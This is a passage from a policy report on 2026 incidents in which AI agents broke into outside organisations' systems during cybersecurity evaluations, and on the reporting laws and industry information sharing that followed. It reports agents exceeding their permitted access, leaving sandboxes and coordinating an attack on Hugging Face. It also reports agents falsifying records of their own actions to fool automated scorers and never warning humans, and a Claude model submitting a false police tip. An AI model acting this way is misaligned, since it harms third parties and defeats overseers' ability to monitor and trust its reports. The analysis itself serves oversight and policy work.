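After their second visit, the investigators still had only about 285 transcripts from OpenAI. To check whether these were enough, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could identify the writer of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to work on a much fuller set. This time they traced 93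 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

OpenAI set the period the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions about how the agents behaved. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The questions therefore did not cover the on-call decision of 27 June or the sighting in May, which was also before the review period. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI said that advisers it had engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but the public record of who knew what inside the company still depends on OpenAI's own account.

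OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also disclosed that its researchers worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This worry affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

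The researchers could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The review at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which METR wants a full investigation to examine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred there. Experiments that remove parts of the data would help establish what caused the behaviour.

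### Where the two reports differ

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. OpenAI's technical report does not contradict any of this.

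The two accounts differ on motive. In its July notice and its technical report, OpenAI described agents that wanted to cheat by finding the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists this as the most common reason for joining. OpenAI's blog post is closer to METR's view than its technical report is. It says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer, because they believed the scorer would reject it.

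The difference matters because a model that tries to fool its scorer is closer to deceiving an overseer than one that looks up an answer. A company that classifies incidents by cause might put the two behaviors in different categories.

The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified the records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it had, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for one of its own actions. METR believed these were the real transcripts, of the kind a scorer would read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant different logs.

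All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automated graders and only rarely people. Investigators depend on these logs, so a developer that reports an incident should be able to explain how it knows its records are accurate.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's notice led Anthropic to search its old test transcripts. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and by the next day it had identified the three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July it contacted Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three organisations. By the time it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)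 on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access and said they believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew that judgement, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

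Even so, publishing within a week was probably the right choice, because the affected organisations could secure their systems without waiting for an explanation of the model's motives. The motives given in any early notice, including OpenAI's, are best treated as provisional.

Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access than OpenAI had. The investigation would initially run for eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff would be free to share confidential information with it. Anthropic also planned to analyse a separate case that UK AISI had reported on 4 August, in which the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

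Anthropic reported a different kind of case on 9 October, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (Anthropic, October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

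In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (Fortune, October 2026) and "Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites..." (The Business Times, October 2026). The tip did little damage, but the police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

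The table compares the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | Who detected it | Time to detection | Whom the developer told first | What the companies published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | About 2 days at Hugging Face; 8 days to OpenAI's alert | Hugging Face, 20 July | Hugging Face's notice, 16 July; OpenAI's notice, 21 July; technical and outside reports, 26 August |
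| Three Anthropic incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest | Irregular and the affected organisations, from 27 July | First account, 30 July; alignment assessment, 9 September |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | More than six months | Affected parties, by 9 September | Short account in the assessment of 9 September |
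| False police tip, July | Anthropic | About two months, including the time to report it | Unclear | Report on unintended actions, 9 October |

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (CNN, August 2026) and "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (The Indian Express, September 2026). Since four developers were affected, OpenAI's practices alone can't explain the incidents.

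The developer's own monitoring did not catch the model's behaviour as it happened in any of the cases in the table. Outsiders do not reliably notice it either. Hugging Face did because it had its own AI-assisted monitoring, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a public software repository automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed its transcripts in July.

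## Incidents that the law requires companies to report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face chose to publish what they knew about the summer's break-ins. California had a law requiring developers to report critical safety incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, reports that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold. New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect in January 2027, so developers might not have to report a similar attack there either.

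### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition appears in California's SB 53, which is available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in an online collection of AI laws. It also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. It covers four kinds of event:

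1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

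The laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it is both foreseeable and material and involves a frontier model contributing materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

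Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. Even if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three states would require its developer to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. By then the thieves could have passed the weights to anyone. Anthropic's proposal that developers report such thefts within 15 days therefore goes further than the law. Similarly, a model that escaped and ran on outside computers for a month would count as a reportable loss of control only if it injured someone.

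### Who reports, to whom and how fast

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases. They may not cover an unfinished model, because it may not have passed the threshold yet. This could matter, since the trouble at OpenAI began during training.

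SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), requires every frontier developer, whatever its size, to report incidents. Some other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
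| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer, for models with a link to the state | Any frontier developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
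| Contents | Date; why the event qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use | The same | Date; why the event qualifies; short description; the state's form must also cover internal use |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |

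The wording of the deadlines may matter as much as their length. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers a critical safety incident, and a company could argue that it has not discovered one until it has confirmed that the event meets the definition. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation.

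OpenAI's July timeline illustrates how the different deadlines could matter. If all three laws had been in force and the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July had qualified as a critical safety incident, the New York and Illinois deadlines would have expired on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

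In all three states, the reporting deadline depends on what the company knows. Anthropic did not notice its January incident for more than six months, so no deadline would have started in that time even if the incident had qualified. The laws partly address this by requiring large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those frameworks. But they do not set a standard for how thoroughly a company must look for them.

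A report that meets the minimum could fit on half a page. The developer would not have to name the victims, state how long the behaviour lasted or explain how it intends to prevent a repeat. All three laws let a developer amend its report if it learns more, but none requires it to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

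Members of the public can report incidents too. The authorities must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. People filling in the public form are also asked to explain why the event qualifies, which an outsider often can't know. Hugging Face, for example, could have described the attack on its servers in detail, but in mid-July it could not have said whose model was responsible or whether that model had deceived its developer.

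### Regular summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires reports even when no incident has occurred. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about in writing. New York and Illinois have similar rules, but developers there need the authority's agreement to use a different schedule.

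These summaries might have given a state earlier warning of the problems at OpenAI, because they cover internal deployment before anything has gone badly wrong. But companies only have to summarise "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments has little to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a rule encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal risk, but each company decides how thorough its assessment is.

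The states also differ in what they may do with the summaries. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not the summaries, and Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing. A federal security agency may need to see a surprising result from an internal assessment, and a state emergency office may not have the staff to interpret it.

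### The European duties

The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Its reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

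Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to require a report, even if it did not involve stolen weights or a loss of control. But this definition, like most of the American one, covers only incidents that cause harm.

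The Act does not specify how many days companies have to report. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
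| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

Companies have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because a breach can spread while officials wait and because connecting a death to a model's output may take longer.

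The initial report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. It must also recommend what the authorities should do. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company's monitoring has found, including near misses.

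Companies that sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the Act but is not committed to the Code's timetable. The Act's reporting duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, which was 12 days after OpenAI's first public notice.

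GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The law may not have required it to. The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it reaches the market, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. The Act's list of harms also doesn't mention break-ins, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. OpenAI may have reported the incident as a precaution because a regulator was about to gain enforcement powers.

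### The Hugging Face break-in and the deception category

Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the break-in, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars, so only the deception category could have required a report to California. In an article published days after OpenAI's first notice, Arnold and Llerena divided that category into three elements and tested the incident against each. The August reports added evidence, but it is still uncertain whether the law required OpenAI to report the incident.

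**Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguably deceptive, but said the agents may also have merely been using every available means to solve the task. In July there was no public evidence of whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

The case for deception is now stronger, because METR found that many agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and that some had made the record show false results of their own actions. But the law covers deception that aims to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring", and an automated scorer is not clearly either. OpenAI and METR disagreed over whether agents had falsified the logs, and the answer could determine whether the law required a report. However, the law's wording could also cover a failed attempt.

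**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this element. It happened during an evaluation, but one meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a sealed environment. As far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI's later account supports them, because agents had begun leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training, weeks before the break-in. A company could still argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, and that "this behavior" in the statute covers whatever means the model chooses. That reading seems strained, but the text does not rule it out.

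**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but point out that most improvements in capability do too. A break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less serious than one that kills more than 50 people.

However, the definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. But the law doesn't specify a baseline for deciding whether the risk increased. A company could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the incident with its previous model, its own earlier estimate or what the public already knew.

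A company must report an incident only if it meets all three elements. If each element has a 70% chance of being met, and the three are independent, the chance that the company must report is about 34%. A company that wanted to stay silent could therefore credibly argue that it did not have to report, even if it thought each element was probably met.

Often only an investigation can show whether a model deceived its developer. At OpenAI, the best evidence came from outside researchers who read the agents' reasoning in August. Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require a company to have this kind of information before it has any duty to report, even though incident reports are supposed to produce it.

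"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Anthropic's models had acted recklessly in four break-ins but had not tried to conceal what they did. If that is right, the deception category does not apply to these incidents. A model can therefore break into several real organisations without the company having to report it, as long as the model does not try to conceal what it did and nobody is injured.

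Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 53, believes that his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He told Mission Local that the bill had several triggers for its requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

### Narrow and broad triggers

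The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions partly because too many reports would hide the serious ones. Two months before the break-ins, it also argued that vague terms lead each company to interpret its duty differently, so the results can't be compared.

Unlike raw alerts, confirmed break-ins have so far been too few to overwhelm a state office with reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have together disclosed roughly ten cases in which their models entered outside organisations' systems during tests, though others may have gone undetected.

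The argument about vagueness is stronger, and it counts against the existing laws, because their deception category is vague as well as narrow. A trigger can be both broad and precise. For example, a law could require a company to report whenever it confirms that its model has entered another organisation's computers without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic incidents, and the company's lawyers would not have to decide what the model intended.

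Arnold and Llerena want companies to report before harm occurs. They mainly argue that a law limited to deaths and enormous losses provides little information that the government and the public would not get anyway. This is mostly right, but if a hospital's systems fail and patients die, everyone may know about the deaths while only the developer knows that its model caused the failure. A report after the event would reveal the model's role, but too late to prevent the harm, and very few of the incidents made public so far would have led to a report under such a law.

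Under the proposal, companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. More generally, companies would report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

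This is a good account of what officials should want to know, but it would be a poor legal test for when a company must report. Each company would have to decide what counts as unexpected, and a developer that had seen its agents misbehave for weeks might no longer be surprised by it. The Forum's complaint about inconsistent reports would fully apply. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to refine the categories as it learns, which would help as long as the agency had people who understood the subject.

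They also want governments to know more about the models that companies have not released, which are usually the most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. The state laws cover these models if they are large enough, but companies would not ordinarily have to report a model's misbehaviour during internal use. The laws also tie public transparency reports to release, so the public may learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company. GovAI similarly recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

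A law's wording could make a large difference to what companies must report. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, borrows the states' definition of catastrophic risk and their term "critical safety incident". According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer, and loss of control. The commentator, who is not a lawyer, interprets loss of control as including any escape from a test sandbox, which the company would have to report to the federal government within 72 hours.

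On that reading, OpenAI would have owed a report by about the end of May, when an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. The break-in came about six weeks later. The commentary also argues that no networked environment is completely secure, so escapes may be common. If they are, the Forum's fear of too many reports would be most justified for these incidents. Nobody outside the companies knows how common escapes are, which is a reason to collect reports for a year or two and then adjust the threshold.

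### A short notice, then a full account

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because it expects them to produce unreliable reports or place unrealistic demands on people who are still containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena largely agree. They suggest that when a rapid report would interfere with containment, a company first send a simple notice, then a thorough report once it has resolved the incident or when officials ask for one.

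Limiting the notice to what happened, when and to whom would settle most of the argument about deadlines. A company can confirm within three days that its model broke into another firm's servers without knowing why. Anthropic later withdrew part of its first explanation, and would have had less to correct in a notice of this kind.

The European Code already works this way. The three states require only the first step, since their reports are short and any amendment is optional. New York could add the second step without a new law, because the RAISE Act authorises its office to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident.

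Reporting in two stages would do less to settle the dispute over scope, because someone would still have to define which events require the first notice. But a notice that takes an hour to write is easier to justify for a wide range of events than a full investigation. Lawmakers could require notices for every confirmed escape or unauthorised entry, and a full account only for serious cases and those that officials select. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar scheme, in which light duties apply to broad categories of events and heavier disclosure requirements apply to narrow ones.

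The arrangement depends on officials who can tell which short notices need a closer look, and the Forum is right that an office able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. OpenAI's own on-call staff saw the June attack traffic and decided that the test could continue. A state official who had only a three-sentence notice of the same event might well have judged it no better.

### How California is carrying out its law

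California now takes confidential incident reports from developers and members of the public through a secure portal, which is part of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center and is linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of internal risk.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the choices that California still faces. It describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. The researchers expect early decisions, including how the state sorts information about incidents, to shape California's management of AI risks for years. They conclude that California will need to ensure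 that companies report enough about serious incidents.

This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the study favors the law, which it calls a critical first step. Its contributors also know the people involved on both sides. One has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

California may find it difficult to change the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53's section on incident reports lets Cal OES make regulations to recognise equivalent federal requirements, but not to widen the list of incidents. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a separate yearly review of who the law should cover, which will recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review is not required to consider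 what counts as a critical safety incident, and public comments closed on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The first recommendations from that review and Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed are both due by 1 January 2027. Cal OES must combine the information in its report and remove companies' names. New York's first such report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. If California's officials keep to their reading of the law, the state's report on 2026 does not have to mention the Hugging Face break-in.

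## Sharing between competing companies

Under the reporting laws, companies send their reports to officials, which does little to warn rival developers, whose models may have the same flaws. The main private channel for warning competitors directly is the agreement signed in March 2025 by the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### What the agreement covers

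The agreement concerns risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Frontier Model Forum lists three categories of information that members can share:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
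- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it. Members might share who the attackers are, how they get in and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern, which could contribute to large-scale harm. Examples include the ability to help with CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

A complaint about biased or inaccurate answers would normally fall outside all three. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that warnings reach the teams who can act on them and don't get lost among minor ones.

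Members can use what they receive for nine purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection, profile attackers and compile signs of a break-in |
| Safe development of models | Improve safety-specific development, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap |
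| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
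| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

Several of these uses overlap, and all of them must serve safety or security. This limit may be hard to enforce, because a warning can reveal something about how a rival builds its safeguards, and an engineer who reads it will still know this when she moves to a commercial project.

The Forum has published little about how the exchange works. It describes legal and technical arrangements that keep the information confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that all the members were party to a voluntary "side agreement" (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The phrase suggests that signing is separate from membership, which might make it easier to include companies that don't want to join the Forum.

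The full text of the agreement is not public. Outsiders know that sharing is voluntary, but not whether a company can choose which members receive its warning or send one anonymously. They also don't know whether a member that never contributes still receives the others' warnings, whether a recipient may pass a warning to a government, or what happens to a company that misuses one. Without knowing these terms, outsiders can't easily judge whether members would keep sharing when it went against their own interests.

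### How a jailbreak warning would travel

Suppose a tester at one of the six companies finds a new type of jailbreak that gets the company's model to answer questions about biological weapons that it should refuse. The tester suspects that the jailbreak would also work on other companies' models.

The finding is a vulnerability, and its connection with biological weapons puts it well within the agreement's scope. A jailbreak that only made the model swear probably would not qualify. If the tester also found that the model's answers were good enough to help someone build a weapon, that would be a capability of concern, which the company could also share.

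The company then has to decide when to tell the others. If it waits until it has repaired its own model, a leak is less likely to hurt its customers, but its rivals' models stay exposed in the meantime. The Forum's public summaries don't address this choice. Once the company shares the finding, it can send a description and sample prompts to safety teams at the other five members. Developers outside the Forum would not receive them through this channel.

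A recipient would probably start by trying the jailbreak on its own models, which counts as a model evaluation. If the jailbreak worked, engineers could adjust a classifier to block it, train the model to refuse such requests, and search the company's logs for customers who had already used it. Each of these steps fits at least one of the nine permitted uses.

The recipient's sales team could not show the jailbreak to a customer as proof that the discoverer's model is unsafe, because winning business is not one of the listed purposes. The recipient also could not use the material to make its own model better at biology in general, because the agreement allows the material to be used in model development only for safety.

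### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum describes the results of sharing in positive but general terms. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. By May, according to its brief, sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

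The Forum did not disclose how many warnings members had shared or which companies had sent them, and it gave no example of a member repairing a model as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often members exchange warnings. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and how often recipients made changes in response.

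The most specific public example of sharing involves a threat that is commercial as well as safety-related. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", and it is adversarial when done on a large scale in breach of the teacher's terms of service. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the companies wanted to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

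There is a safety argument for including distillation. As Meserole explained to Congress, a student model can acquire its teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and if the developer releases the student openly, anyone can misuse it. But distillation also lets a competitor build a cheaper rival product, so the companies would have reason to fight it even if it were safe. Distillation fits the agreement's "threats" category only if breaking the terms of service counts as unauthorised access.

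Companies probably find it easier to share this kind of threat than their own failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting a failure does a company 10 units of harm through embarrassment and legal risk, and that the warning gives each of the other five members 4 units of benefit. If all six companies share one failure each, every company loses 10 units and gains 20. A company that stays silent while the others share still gains 20 but loses nothing, so each has a reason to stay silent.

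A company might lose only 1 unit by reporting attempted copying, because it is the victim. It may also benefit directly if its rivals recognise the same accounts and help to identify who is behind them. Companies therefore have enough self-interest to share such reports, but sharing reports of their own failures depends on trust that others will do the same. The Forum's May brief recognises part of this problem, saying that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

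The events of 2026 are consistent with this reasoning. When OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' messages and internet access in May, the company could have shared this as a weakness or as a sign of model autonomy, which is one of the agreement's examples. The public record shows no warning through the Forum before OpenAI's notice of 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its transcripts. An earlier warning might have helped Anthropic find its own incidents weeks sooner. A confidential warning may be missing from the public record, but if Anthropic received one, it did not start its search until much later.

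Members reveal some of their own models' weaknesses when they share jailbreaks, but this is not very embarrassing because nearly every model is vulnerable to some jailbreak. It is harder to admit that a model attacked a real company without anyone asking it to, or that staff saw signs of the attack and let it continue. On 9 September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Other companies also lacked one, according to a response Axios quoted. OpenAI published its misalignment framework a week later, almost 18 months after the Forum's agreement.

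Companies sometimes learn about failures from a tester that works with several of them. On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another lab, which it did not name. Such a tester can notice when models from different companies fail in similar ways, and it has less reason than the developers to keep quiet about it.

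### The tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own internal safety tests on each other's released models. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

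OpenAI's tests fell into four groups.

| What OpenAI tested | Main result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Whether a model puts its developer's instructions ahead of a user's | Strong; slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini |
| Making up facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, but often wrong when they did answer |
| Scheming, or pursuing hidden aims | Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

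These scores don't rank the models fairly, and OpenAI warned against using them that way. In the tests of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts people had found that defeated particular OpenAI models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Errors by the automated grader also affected the jailbreak results. After OpenAI accounted for those errors, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one scenario.

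When Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, o3 behaved most robustly and the other three went along with harmful requests more often, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model from either company seemed seriously misaligned. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of Techzine's article, adds that the Claude models were more cautious but often agreed too readily with users (sycophancy) and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

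OpenAI learned something from the exercise, though perhaps not much. Anthropic tested for behaviours that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasise, such as whistleblowing. Otherwise, the problems Anthropic identified were largely ones OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the tests revealed a serious danger it had missed, though it might have been reluctant to admit to one.

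The exercise also came too late to affect any decision to release the models. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the companies published their results. Each company tested only the other's public models, so neither could have seen behaviour like that in 2026, when most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

Soon after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's digest. Such an arrangement can be fragile when the company under test can end it, though the withdrawal doesn't invalidate the results. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba still wanted more of this work. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that he saw cooperation as increasingly important as AI entered a "consequential" stage.

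### Musk's proposal for tests before release

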